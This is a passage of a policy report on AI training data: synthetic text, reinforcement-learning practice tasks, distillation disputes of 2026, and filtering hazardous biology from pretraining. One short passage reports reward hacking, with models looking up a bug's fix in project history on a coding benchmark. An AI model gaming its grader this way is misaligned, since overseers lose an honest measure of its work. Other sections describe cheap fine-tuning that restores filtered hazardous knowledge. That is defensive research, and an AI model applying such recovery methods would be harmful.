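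Checking generated text may reduce the need for new human text. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) studies whether a model can learn from its own outputs, with no extra human answers, if something filters out the bad ones. It analyzes linear regression, a far simpler problem than language, but also cites experiments in which checked synthetic data beat a full human-written dataset.

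Most of this theory concerns many rounds of training, but a developer who rewrites human documents does only one. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) tested that case on more than a thousand models in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*. Mixing rephrased text with natural text did not degrade performance at the scales they studied and often improved it. Textbook-style text written from scratch often hurt performance, even when mixed with plenty of natural text, which fits Cosmopedia's poor score.

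Model collapse gives little power to people who withhold text. Developers will still need human writing to prevent it, but the writing can be old, and an open corpus is a permanent stock of such writing.

### Who may license generated text

Open-corpus builders disagree about whether to include generated text. Kandpal and colleagues left it out of the Common Pile because they had doubts about generators trained on unlicensed text. Pleias thinks that openly licensed seeds and a generator whose licence puts no limits on its output are enough to resolve the issue in most jurisdictions. Nguyen and colleagues adopted a similar rule for MixtureVitae and put its generated text in their lowest-risk category, along with CC BY articles.

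The disagreement persists partly because the two sides are talking about different rights. A generator's licence can settle whether the company that made the model will object to someone training on the output, but the company can't grant rights in the novels and news stories the model learned from. FineWeb's database licence has the same limit. How much this matters depends on whether the output contains protected material from the training data. A memorised song lyric does, but a new maths problem about flour probably doesn't.

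Even by Pleias' own reasoning, SYNTH's position is less simple than the announcement suggests, because it also depends on Google's terms. Pleias named Qwen, DeepSeek and GPT-OSS as models that no longer restrict the use of their output. But the examples came from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Pleias built its question-writing generator on Google's Gemma 3, neither of which is on that list.

The Wikipedia articles used as seeds have a share-alike licence, but Pleias released SYNTH under a permissive one, with credit to the original articles. Copyright does not protect facts, so a new question and answer about Scipio Africanus is probably fine. But SYNTH includes translation tasks, and a translation or close paraphrase of an article could well count as an adaptation, which would fall under the share-alike terms.

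A developer could avoid the dispute over generators by training one only on open text. The FinePhrase results make this look feasible, since a generator needs only about a billion parameters and Comma has seven billion. The developer would first have to train Comma to follow instructions, though.

*Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining* (Yang et al., 2026) offers a way around that. The method finds pairs of related documents within a training corpus, such as a research paper and code that implements it, and trains a model to write one from the other. That model then writes new documents at scale. Because it learns from the same corpus that it expands, it needs no outside model and no instructions. Compared with repeating the original text, the method gave up to 60% of the improvement that 20 times more unique text would give. Applied to the Common Pile, it would generate text with no unlicensed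 sources, apart from whatever mislabelled documents the Common Pile already contains.

### Can it replace withheld text?

On quantity alone, the answer is yes. If a developer expanded the filtered Common Pile as heavily as Pleias expanded Wikipedia, it would have more than 400 trillion tokens, more than Epoch AI's central estimate for all public human text. But the total would mean very little, because Niklaus and colleagues found that the variety a single prompt can produce levels off at about 20 billion tokens, and Yang et al.'s 60% is a best case.

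Generated text is a poor substitute for knowledge missing from the seed texts. For example, people still have to report the news before a model can rephrase it.

But a generator trained on a newspaper's archive can pass on facts from it to a developer the newspaper has refused. Pleias limits this by tying each answer to a seed passage, but a less careful developer could prompt the generator for facts directly. A refusal therefore protects the facts in a text only if every developer of a popular generator respects it.

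One objection to this approach is that it depends on the unlicensed text it is supposed to replace. SmolLM2, the 1.7-billion-parameter model that generated FinePhrase, was trained on 11 trillion tokens. If website owners had managed to withhold their pages from everyone ten years ago, SmolLM2 would not exist. This is a good reason not to cite SYNTH or FinePhrase as proof that AI never needed copyrighted text. But it doesn't help anyone who wants to restrict data now, because the generators already exist. Anyone can download SmolLM2, which takes up about 3.4 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter.

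### When one company does everything

Generated text also undermines the proposal by Hausenloy and colleagues to regulate the separate parties in the data supply chain. Thakur and Hausenloy observe that with synthetic data the generators, processors and trainers are the same people. If a company writes its own training text, there is no vendor to check the customer's identity and no transfer of data that an outsider might see.

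Some of the proposed mechanisms would still work in a weaker form. A developer could report its seeds, prompts and generators to an auditor, and filter what the generator writes. Canary tokens would be less reliable, because a model that rewrites a tagged document will probably drop the random string. A scan of the finished training set would then find nothing, so the duty to scan would have to cover the seeds too.

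Thakur and Hausenloy name three dangers of synthetic data. Malicious actors could mass-produce misleading training data, models could drift away from how people talk and what they value, and small biases could grow as models are retrained on their own output. They argue that synthetic data could also help govern frontier AI. A developer could generate thousands of deceptive prompts and train its model to resist them. It could generate extra examples where real data is scarce, such as financial transactions in rural areas. It could also agree on a set of values with ethicists and other experts, collect a small body of text that reflects them, and generate much more like it, discarding any that doesn't fit those values.

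SYNTH is better evidence for this than anything in their paper. Pleias wrote hedging and refusals into a fifth of its questions and chose which subjects to cover, and its models tend to decline questions about other subjects. A developer who generates all of its training text can evidently decide a good deal about what a model knows and how it behaves.

Developers decide what their generated text contains. Thakur and Hausenloy suggest that companies would use this control for their own reasons, such as better products and fewer scandals, but they don't say who could make an unwilling company do so. Developers can also use generated text to teach a model more about a subject. Pleias expanded about 93 million tokens of telecommunications standards and articles into 460 million, and raised its small model's score on a telecoms test from 41.6% to 56.7%. Somebody with a collection of hazardous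 papers could try the same thing.

Regulators could still monitor computing power, because generating text uses chips. Estimates compiled by Niklaus and colleagues show that the computing power needed varies enormously with the generator.

| Dataset | Generator | Tokens (billions) | H100-hours | Hours per billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinePhrase | SmolLM2 1.7B | 486 | 14,700 | 30 |
| SYNTH | Fine-tuned models | 80 | 4,000 | 50 |
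| Cosmopedia | Mixtral 8x7B | 25 | over 10,000 | over 400 |
| REWIRE | Llama 3.3 70B | 400 | 352,000 | 880 |

Pleias' own count for SYNTH is higher, at 6,145 hours.

Generating synthetic text can take more compute than training a small model on it, but for a very large model it may take only a small fraction of the training compute. By the Chinchilla rule, a training run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 18 trillion tokens. Generating all of them at FinePhrase's rate would take about 540,000 H100-hours. Even at the chips' theoretical peak, that is at most 2 × 10²⁴ operations, or 2% of the training run. At REWIRE's rate, generation could take more than half as many operations as training.

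The compute rules determine whether the compute used to generate text counts towards a model's training compute. Generation is also harder to spot than training. A large training run needs thousands of chips working closely together, but a generator handles each document separately, so a company could spread the work over many small sites or rent the chips a few at a time.

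## Practice tasks and other models' outputs

Most developers, unlike Pleias with SYNTH, teach a model to answer like an assistant in post-training, using data that open corpora mostly lack. Much of the gap between the best models and the rest now comes from post-training. The clearest public evidence comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which in January 2025 released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. DeepSeek built R1 on the same pretrained network as its ordinary chatbot, V3. It trained one copy of that network further, using only practice problems with checkable answers, and the copy's score on AIME, a difficult American maths competition for school students, rose from about 16% to more than 70%. The pretraining text had not changed, so a limit on further text would not have prevented the gain.

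### What a practice task consists of

This kind of practice is called reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes whatever led to high scores more likely. Barber and Denain, who gathered the views of 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI's newsletter in early 2026, distinguish the environment from the task. The environment is the set of actions open to the model, such as running code or clicking buttons, and the surroundings that determine what those actions do. A task is an instruction plus a grader. Vendors often sell the two together and use the words loosely.

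Suppose an open-source calendar library gives the wrong date when someone adds a month to 31 January. The programmers who fixed this bug also wrote tests that fail on the old code and pass on the new. A task builder takes the code from just before the fix, without the new tests, and puts it in a sealed virtual computer where the model can read files, edit them and run commands. The model's instruction is the original bug report. When the model stops, the grader adds the new tests and runs the full test suite. The attempt scores 1 if the new tests pass and the old ones still do, and 0 otherwise.

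The model tries the same task many times, say 16. DeepSeek's method for R1, called GRPO, turns the scores into a training signal by comparing each attempt with its group:

signal = (score − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores.

If 4 of the 16 attempts succeed, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets a signal of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every signal is zero and the model learns nothing. Barber and Denain's interviewees therefore want tasks that the model solves at least 2% or 3% of the time. One suggested dropping a task once the rate reaches about 70%, since a practice task, unlike a book, becomes less useful as models improve.

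The builders' biggest worry is reward hacking, when a model scores well without doing the work. In the calendar example, a careless builder might leave the project's later history on the virtual computer, where the model could look up the fix. Models have done this on a well-known coding benchmark.

The library's code is openly licensed, as is most of the raw Common Pile. The scarce part is the work of turning that code into a task that is solvable, hard enough and difficult to cheat on.

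### How far automatic checks go

DeepSeek called its practice-only model R1-Zero. For maths, software compared the model's final answer with the known one, and for programming it ran the code against tests. People had written the questions and final answers, largely for exams and competitions, but nobody wrote out solutions for the model to copy. DeepSeek listed about 26,000 maths questions for R1, averaging a little over a hundred tokens each, or only about as much text as a couple of dozen novels.

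The computing was cheap too. DeepSeek said all of R1's post-training took 147,000 hours on Nvidia H800 chips, about 5% of the chip time it had reported for pretraining V3. At rental prices, those hours would cost $294,000.

But R1-Zero had faults that a right-or-wrong grader doesn't detect. Its reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages. To make R1, DeepSeek added a few thousand worked examples that people had helped to tidy, and later some 800,000 samples written mostly by its own models. It used a separate model to grade answers to open-ended questions. The method also needs a strong starting model. When DeepSeek gave the same sort of practice to Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, it scored only 47% on AIME.

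Developers have since moved on to office work, which is harder to grade. Barber and Denain describe tasks such as filing an expense report or updating customer records in a copy of a sales program, with a language model sometimes grading the result against written criteria. Maths may be a shrinking share of the work, partly because skill at it doesn't transfer well. Interviewees expected growth in longer tasks that involve several programs.

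### Demonstrations and user logs

When a task has no reliable grader, a developer can pay an expert to do it once, record each step, and train the model to imitate the record. A model can learn something from one good demonstration, while reinforcement learning needs many attempts with differing scores. A founder told Barber and Denain that laboratories behind the frontier tend to prefer demonstrations because large reinforcement-learning systems are hard to build.

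User logs record what people ask a model and what they do with the answers. A coding assistant's logs can show which suggestions a programmer keeps and which they soon delete. Barber and Denain give Cursor, which makes a popular code editor, as an example of a company that can build training tasks from its users' data. A developer without customers has no such logs, and an open corpus can't supply them because people rarely publish their conversations with a chatbot.

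Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that some Chinese laboratories have bought transcripts of conversations with American models from resellers, who often saved the conversations without the users' knowledge.

### Who makes the tasks and who pays

Several of the big suppliers, such as Surge, Mercor, Turing and Handshake, started by hiring people to label data or write answers and now sell environments as well. Surge had revenue of $1.2 billion in 2024, according to Dataconomy (2025). Newer firms are more specialised. Mechanize, for example, builds a small number of elaborate coding environments, reportedly for Anthropic among others, and has offered engineers salaries of up to $500,000. The market is also consolidating, and Mercor has bought the environment maker Deeptune (Futurum Group, *Mercor Bets on Real-World AI Training*).

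Barber and Denain collected these prices:

| Item | Reported price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Simple replica of a website | About $20,000 |
| Detailed replica of a product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| A vendor's contract with one laboratory | Often six or seven figures a quarter |
| Exclusive rights | Four to five times the ordinary price |

Estimates of total spending vary a lot. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an investor's analysis, estimated that Anthropic was spending only tens of millions a year with coding and computer-use vendors, and expected laboratories' spending to grow three to five times into 2026. Even fivefold growth would keep Anthropic's spending with these vendors below half a billion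 dollars. The two figures may measure different things, since a budget under discussion can include staff and in-house work as well as payments to vendors. Both are small beside the roughly $19 billion that Barber and Denain cite as a projection of OpenAI's research computing spending in 2026.

Laboratories increasingly build practice tasks themselves, which avoids paying a vendor's margin and keeps their training priorities secret. They also work with software companies that know their own products, as Anthropic does with Benchling, which makes software for biologists. Other companies refuse to cooperate. Amazon blocks most AI agents from its site and has sued Perplexity over a shopping agent. But a task builder who can't use a real website can build an imitation, as vendors have done with Airbnb's.

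### Open collections of tasks

Some environments are free for anyone to download. Prime Intellect, a start-up, runs a public hub for them and has paid bounties for new ones. *RL Environments at Scale* (Brown, 2025) describes the company's open tools and a post-training run on 500 chips for a model with more than 100 billion parameters. Hugging Face's *Environments* lists others, including a command-line terminal, a notebook for running code and old Atari games.

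Open collections of practice tasks are strongest where solutions are easy to check. In 2025 John Yang and colleagues released SWE-smith, which plants bugs in 128 open-source projects, partly with language models, and keeps those that break an existing test, for a total of 50,000 tasks. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on recorded solutions, and it solved 40% of SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of fixing real bugs. The best private models did much better. The recorded solutions came from Anthropic's Claude, so unlike the tasks, they were not open.

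Private environments seem to be well ahead of open ones in office software and other work where a convincing replica is expensive to build. A high price doesn't guarantee quality, though, and one researcher complained to Barber and Denain about the many useless environments built around buggy copies of websites. The size of the gap is a guess, because nobody seems to have trained the same model on open and on private tasks to measure it.

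### Learning from a stronger model

A developer who lacks good tasks or demonstrations can train on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. In DeepSeek's own experiment, the small Qwen model that reached 47% on AIME through practice reached about 73% when trained on R1's written solutions instead.

Training a model on another model's outputs doesn't take much data. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one paper from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. The researchers also warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original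 work.

OpenAI's terms of service restrict using its models' output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms forbid training competing systems without permission. Like websites' terms, these bind only people who accept them, and someone who downloads ChatGPT answers posted by a stranger does not accept the terms by doing so. Copyright gives the companies little protection, because US law covers only works with a human author.

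Many open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, come with permission to train other models on their outputs. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence and explicitly allows users to distil it. Since Llama 3.1, Meta has let people train other models on Llama's output if they put "Llama" at the start of the new model's name. A developer can run these models on its own chips, where no provider sees the questions or can cut off the answers.

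### The accusations of 2026

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all said in February 2026 that others had distilled their models without permission. OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories' work, according to a memo described in the Taipei Times (2026). Google reported a campaign of 100,000 queries to its Gemini models, according to Lawfare. Anthropic published the most numbers, first in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) and then in its September report.

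| Published | Company accused | Period | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | Not given | Over 150,000 |
| February | Moonshot | Not given | Over 3.4 million |
| February | MiniMax | Not given | Over 13 million |
| September | Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| September | Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| September | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |

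The Alibaba count changed quickly. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic told US senators in June it had seen nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June. Alibaba's use may have surged, or Anthropic may have traced more of it later. If each exchange averaged a thousand tokens, 151 million exchanges would be about a third the size of the filtered Common Pile.

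Anthropic also says that DeepSeek and Moonshot used Claude to answer some of their customers' requests without telling the customers, and kept the results for training.

The US government took the companies' side. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House's science and technology office, accused mainly China-based groups of "industrial-scale campaigns" in an April memo covered in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA named six firms (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) in a joint advisory. The agencies said the firms had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site.

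None of the three firms accused in February had responded when TechInformed published its story, and Alibaba had not replied to the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, when Chen and Zhang reported the June accusation in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026). China's commerce ministry called the advisory's allegations groundless and distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026). The ministry had said in July that many American companies distil Chinese models. Chen and Li also object that the advisory gave no evidence.

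Outsiders can't inspect Anthropic's logs, and the company has a commercial interest in the dispute and has long supported limits on China's access to chips. But the counts are specific, and three competing companies and three agencies describe the same practice. The accusation about R1 itself is weaker. Mahmood, testifying to a House committee in April 2026, called R1 the product of a distillation attack and pointed to DeepSeek's description of using external data. DeepSeek had told reviewers at the journal *Nature* that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models, though its pretraining text included web pages that may contain answers from those models.

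An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. R1-Zero's training gives some support to the second view, because the model made its largest gains from automatic checks, with no teacher's solutions to copy.

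### Would customer checks work?

Post-training data is in some respects easier to withhold than pretraining text. Its owners keep it private, a few laboratories buy most of it, and the contracts are large enough to leave records. Tasks also become less useful as models improve. Anyone who copied FineWeb in 2024 can still use it, but a strong model may learn almost nothing from a set of coding tasks from that year. Frontier developers therefore need a continuing supply of tasks, which others could cut off, while less advanced developers can still use last year's.

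However, the supply of practice tasks is hard to concentrate. A simple website replica costs less than a car, and Barber and Denain's interviewees thought subject knowledge and prompting skill mattered more for creating tasks than training in machine learning.

Models also write more of the practice tasks. SWE-smith automated much of its task writing. Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude to help develop its training environments, and that DeepSeek had Claude grade other models' answers. In 2025 Andrew Zhao and colleagues built Absolute Zero, a system in which one model invents and solves small programming puzzles while ordinary software checks the answers. People are still the bottleneck for realistic tasks, mainly because somebody has to check the quality. One researcher told Barber and Denain that making sure contractors aren't just using language models is an ongoing problem.

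Hausenloy and colleagues propose know-your-customer checks on data vendors, which would have to work in this market. American vendors could probably comply at little cost, since they already negotiate contracts with each buyer. If they refused a Chinese laboratory, it could turn to domestic suppliers. The Reuters review found Chinese companies writing software to automate distillation and specialist workers preparing the training material. The laboratory could also use open environments, build its own or distil an open-weight model. Refusal would delay the laboratory and raise its costs, and might reduce quality in the most specialised fields.

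Anthropic's experience is the closest thing to a trial of such checks. The company does not sell Claude in China, looks for suspicious customers and closes their accounts. It traced the traffic to particular laboratories, but the exchanges it counted rose from about 16 million in February's report to more than 180 million in September's. Better detection may explain part of the rise. Uren (2026) argues in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* that the United States won't stop the practice. The checks identified users much better than they kept them out. A task vendor has one advantage over Anthropic, since it has a handful of customers to vet instead of millions.

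Customer checks on American laboratories would mostly turn up names that the government already knows. The contents of their orders would be more informative. A large order for tasks about breaking into computer networks would show what a laboratory wants its next model to do, months before anyone could test the model. Vendors don't always know how customers use their environments, and they never see what laboratories build in-house, so the laboratories would have to report as well.

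Anthropic says that in its own research, a model distilled from a frontier model gained dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the exchanges it was trained on contained little about those subjects. If that holds generally, an inspector could read through harmless-looking coding transcripts and miss the danger.

A developer that gets all its training tasks free still has to pay for the computing to train on them. Mechanize estimates that a lab spends about $2,400 on computing per task, more than most tasks cost to buy.

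## Withholding hazardous biological data

Withholding ordinary text would not slow AI training much, because developers already have trillions of tokens of it. Biosecurity researchers accept that training will go ahead and want only to exclude the small part of the data that could help someone make a dangerous pathogen. This could fail if a model infers the missing knowledge from the rest of its training data, or if someone later trains it on the excluded data. Since 2025, several groups have tested both possibilities on language models and on models of genes and proteins.

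### Filtering a language model's training text

The most complete public test is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of EleutherAI, the group behind the Common Pile, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The team trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, mostly from the web corpus DCLM. The models differed mainly in how the team had filtered the text.

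The filter had two stages. For the first, the team had Llama 3.3 70B list the key terms in 24,453 documents on dual-use biology, which is research that could help or harm people. Software then flagged any training document containing two or more of those terms. This step took little computation and cleared about 92% of the pretraining documents. In the second stage, a small classifier trained partly on expert-labelled examples checked the flagged documents, and those it classified as harmless were restored. Filtering took a day and a half on 80 H100 chips, and the classifier used less than 1% as much computation as training.

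For the main 500 billion tokens, the team skipped the second-stage classifier and dropped every flagged document, 8.42% of the total. Much of that was probably harmless biology, since the team chose to remove too much rather than too little. They used the classifier only in one version of the last 50 billion tokens, which contained extra science and instruction material, and it cut the share removed from 9.36% to 4.96%. According to EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* blog post, the version without the classifier reduced hazardous knowledge a bit more but slightly lowered MMLU scores.

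O'Brien and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for weapons knowledge but are not dangerous themselves. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on this test, compared with 25% for guessing. The team therefore dropped items that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, and added a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version. The team saw no overall loss in general knowledge, everyday reasoning or reading.

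Anyone who downloads a model can keep training it, so the team also tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps of such training. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of training on biology text. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text, as a user with no harmful intent might do, also broke the safeguards added after pretraining but did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

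That is a big improvement on earlier methods, but 305 million tokens is only about 1/1,800 of what the models saw in pretraining. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the computing for such an attack would cost less than $100, assuming the attacker already has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues agree that the computing is cheap and suspect that the text is the main obstacle. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, even though they contain only harmless stand-ins. If they are right, the filter's strength depends mostly on how hard it is to assemble a good small dataset.

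Filtering also cannot stop a model from using information that someone gives it at run time. The filtered models answered well when the team gave them a passage containing the answer. An additional safeguard called circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material, prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood further training and supplied passages together. The researchers point out that a person who can search for such a passage could read it themselves. A company that runs its model on its own servers could make use of this weakness by connecting a filtered model to a library of sensitive biology for vetted users only.

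Filtering seems to work for precise facts but much less well for general behaviour. Other researchers who removed toxic text found that their models sometimes became easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model needs no special knowledge to be rude or to try to comply with a harmful request, whereas it learns laboratory facts from only a few documents. This would explain how the small models Nguyen and colleagues tested could comply with most harmful prompts yet give little useful help.

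### Other experiments on language models

Anthropic's result was smaller. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons before training. The model's score on hazardous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, which the company describes as a 33% reduction in the margin above the 25% expected from guessing. Scores on ordinary tests did not drop significantly. The unfiltered model scored so close to chance on hazardous questions that the experiment could not have shown a large drop.

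Chen and colleagues compared six methods of spotting dangerous documents by testing them on harmful and harmless examples written by a language model. A method that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best. But when they added it to their filter as a second check, the resulting model scored slightly higher on hazardous questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They think the real documents differed too much from the made-up examples. An auditor enforcing a filtering mandate could make the same mistake by approving a classifier based on how it performs on sample documents. Training models with and without the filter and comparing them would be a safer check, but it is expensive.

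Filtering seems to work better as models grow. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. In their largest models, with up to 1.8 billion parameters, filtering reduced performance on medical text as much as cutting the training compute 7,000-fold. They add that a developer could teach the removed material back to a private copy fairly cheaply and offer it to trusted users.

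In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) pretrained models on filtered text while repeatedly training them to get worse at predicting the unwanted kind. At a billion parameters, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much medical text to restore the lost ability as with filtering alone. A drawback is that the developer has to keep a stock of the unwanted text to train against.

These experiments used stand-in topics and, where the size is known, models far smaller than the frontier. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several frontier developers had mentioned filtering for harmful content, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. The Apertus team did publish a check of its finished model, in which Xu and colleagues questioned Apertus 1.5 about military and other dual-use topics, both in its normal form and with its refusals removed.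 They got nothing useful in the cases they tried. Without a comparable model trained on unfiltered data, nobody can tell whether this was due to the training data, the model's limited ability or the choice of questions.

### Models of genes and proteins

Some biological models are trained on DNA or protein sequences instead of text. The Arc Institute and its partners trained Evo 2 to predict the next letter in a DNA sequence, using about 9 trillion base pairs from all domains of life. They deliberately left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes people, other animals and plants. As a result, Evo 2 performed poorly on human viruses, according to *The time window before biological AI spreads*. The makers of ESM3, a protein model, excluded many viral proteins from the training data for its open version, with a similar effect.

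Maiwald and colleagues, a group that includes AISI researchers, tested the method more systematically. They trained protein models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on data with and without viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse on viral proteins and barely changed their results on other proteins. Again, the effect grew with model size. On a test of predicting how changes to a protein affect it, the filtered models gained 99% as much from scale as the unfiltered ones on non-viral proteins, but only 36% as much on viral ones.

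A fairly narrow filter achieved much of the effect of a broader one. In a 650-million-parameter model, removing 4.8% of the data instead of 0.11% increased the loss of ability on viral proteins by only about 60%. This result is encouraging for anyone who wants to restrict as little biological data as possible.

People who have a model's weights and the excluded data can almost entirely undo the effect of filtering hazardous data out of training. The AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering as a reason they can safely release weights. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering is not enough on its own, and that governments or developers may also have to control access to the models or the sensitive data.

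Controlling the data looks feasible in one respect, because the protein models needed data from a given family of viruses to predict its sequences well and learned little about it from other families. But most of the relevant protein data is already public, so controls would come too late for it.

Limits on compute would do little here. The largest of these protein models took roughly 6 × 10²¹ operations to train, less than a thousandth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

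### A tiered system for new data

*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science* in February 2026, proposes that governments control access to the riskiest biological data before anyone publishes it. The idea came out of a meeting for the 50th anniversary of the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists agreed on safety rules for genetic engineering. More than 100 researchers endorsed controls of this kind. A companion paper, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), sets out five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs).

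| Level | Data covered | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Everything not listed below, the vast majority | Anyone |
| BDL-1 | Data that teaches a model the general patterns of viruses infecting animals, plants and other eukaryotes | Users with managed access, whose downloads the host logs and limits |
| BDL-2 | Data on traits of animal viruses, such as which species they infect | Users with accredited identities |
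| BDL-3 | Data on traits of human viruses, such as how easily they spread | Users with approval for a particular purpose, inside a secure environment |
| BDL-4 | Data on variants more dangerous than natural strains | Users screened in advance, inside a secure environment |

In a secure environment, researchers send their code to the data and receive only results that the host has checked. Health researchers already work this way with English patient records. For the most hazardous data, the host would also refuse to let anyone take out the weights of a model trained on it.

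Bloomfield and colleagues want an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules, with members from AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. The scientist in charge of a project would classify its data before collecting any. A local or regional committee would review that decision by a guaranteed deadline, and the board would take the most worrying cases. Scientists could appeal to an independent body. The rules would bind companies as well as university laboratories, unlike many earlier US rules on risky research, which apply only to people who take government money. The proposal would keep the main decisions away from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of basic research, because a funder may not judge its own projects objectively. If Congress did not act, though, the NIH could issue a first version of the rules.

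At present each developer decides for itself which biological data to withhold. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, a co-author of the proposal, told Axios that some developers are making their "best guess" about which viral data to leave out (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026). *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* (Judd, 2026) calls federal biological data fragmented and ungoverned, and proposes a single tiered system to replace the agencies' incompatible agreements.

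### Objections to the tiers

The proposal depends on its authors' assumption, which they admit is unproven, that the most dangerous abilities will come from functional data, such as laboratory measurements that link a virus's genes to how it behaves. Such data is scarce and expensive to produce, so its owners could still withhold it. But some models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If that approach keeps improving, the key ingredient will be the BDL-1 data. The proposal covers only newly created data, so copies of the old sequences would remain free to use.

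Nobody has settled which data the controls should cover, either. Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on biosecurity, asks whether managing data on human pathogens would be enough or whether broader datasets need control too. Broader controls would burden more harmless research. She thinks the best target is the very large datasets that laboratories will produce in the coming years.

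Open-science advocates worry most about emergencies. In *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a University of Virginia academic asks how the levels would have worked at the start of the pandemic. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant, ongoing outbreak. This exception helps once an outbreak is recognized, but in the first days, when a few laboratories have an unfamiliar sample and nobody knows how serious it is, somebody would have to grant it within hours.

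The same academic, who sits on promotion committees, raises a problem of incentives in *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026). Universities have only recently begun to reward scientists for sharing their code and models openly, and most committees would not count a restricted release as an achievement. He was writing about NTI's plan for managed access to biological models, but scientists publishing datasets have the same incentive. Scientists have also complained that the committees guarding the NIH's human genetic data can take months to answer and sometimes seem arbitrary, which is why Bloomfield and colleagues insist on deadlines and appeals.

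The position paper *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) raises a more political objection, that a method for removing dangerous science from training data can also remove unwelcome events or opinions. Someone who filters a public dataset can also influence the models that other people train on it, without those people knowing. The objection is stronger against a general power to filter text than against a limit on a few kinds of virus data, and it is a good reason to publish the filtering criteria.

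Keeping data secret also has drawbacks. *The time window before biological AI spreads* warns that when companies or states hold data that others can't see, outsiders cannot easily judge what their models can do. Restrictions in one country could also move the work to other countries, and Bloomfield and colleagues concede that in the long run their scheme needs every country with major biological laboratories to adopt similar rules.

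### The American rule on bulk personal data

The United States already restricts one kind of biological data based on which country would receive it. The Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data*, which took effect on 8 April 2025, prohibits or restricts transactions that would give certain countries, including China and Russia, access to large amounts of Americans' personal data. The department's *Data Security* page describes the measures as "effectively export controls" and lists AI development, espionage and military work among the ways foreign adversaries could use the data.

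The rule covers health, financial, location and biometric records as well as genomes, once a dataset passes a set size. Human genomic data has the lowest threshold, at 100 people, according to Columbia University's *DOJ Data Security Program*. The threshold is 1,000 for related data, such as records of the chemical marks that switch genes on and off. The restrictions also reach beyond the countries' borders to foreign companies at least half owned by such a country and foreign individuals who work for one, according to UIC's *U.S. Department of Justice Data Security Program*, a guide for researchers at the University of Illinois Chicago.

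The rule protects Americans from being profiled. It does not cover pathogens, since a virus's genome is not personal data. But it shows that a government can control data much as it controls chips when hospitals, sequencing companies and research database operators hold the data and must agree to a transaction before anyone else gets it. A foreign laboratory can download a file from an open server without any such agreement.

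### Open licences and safe content

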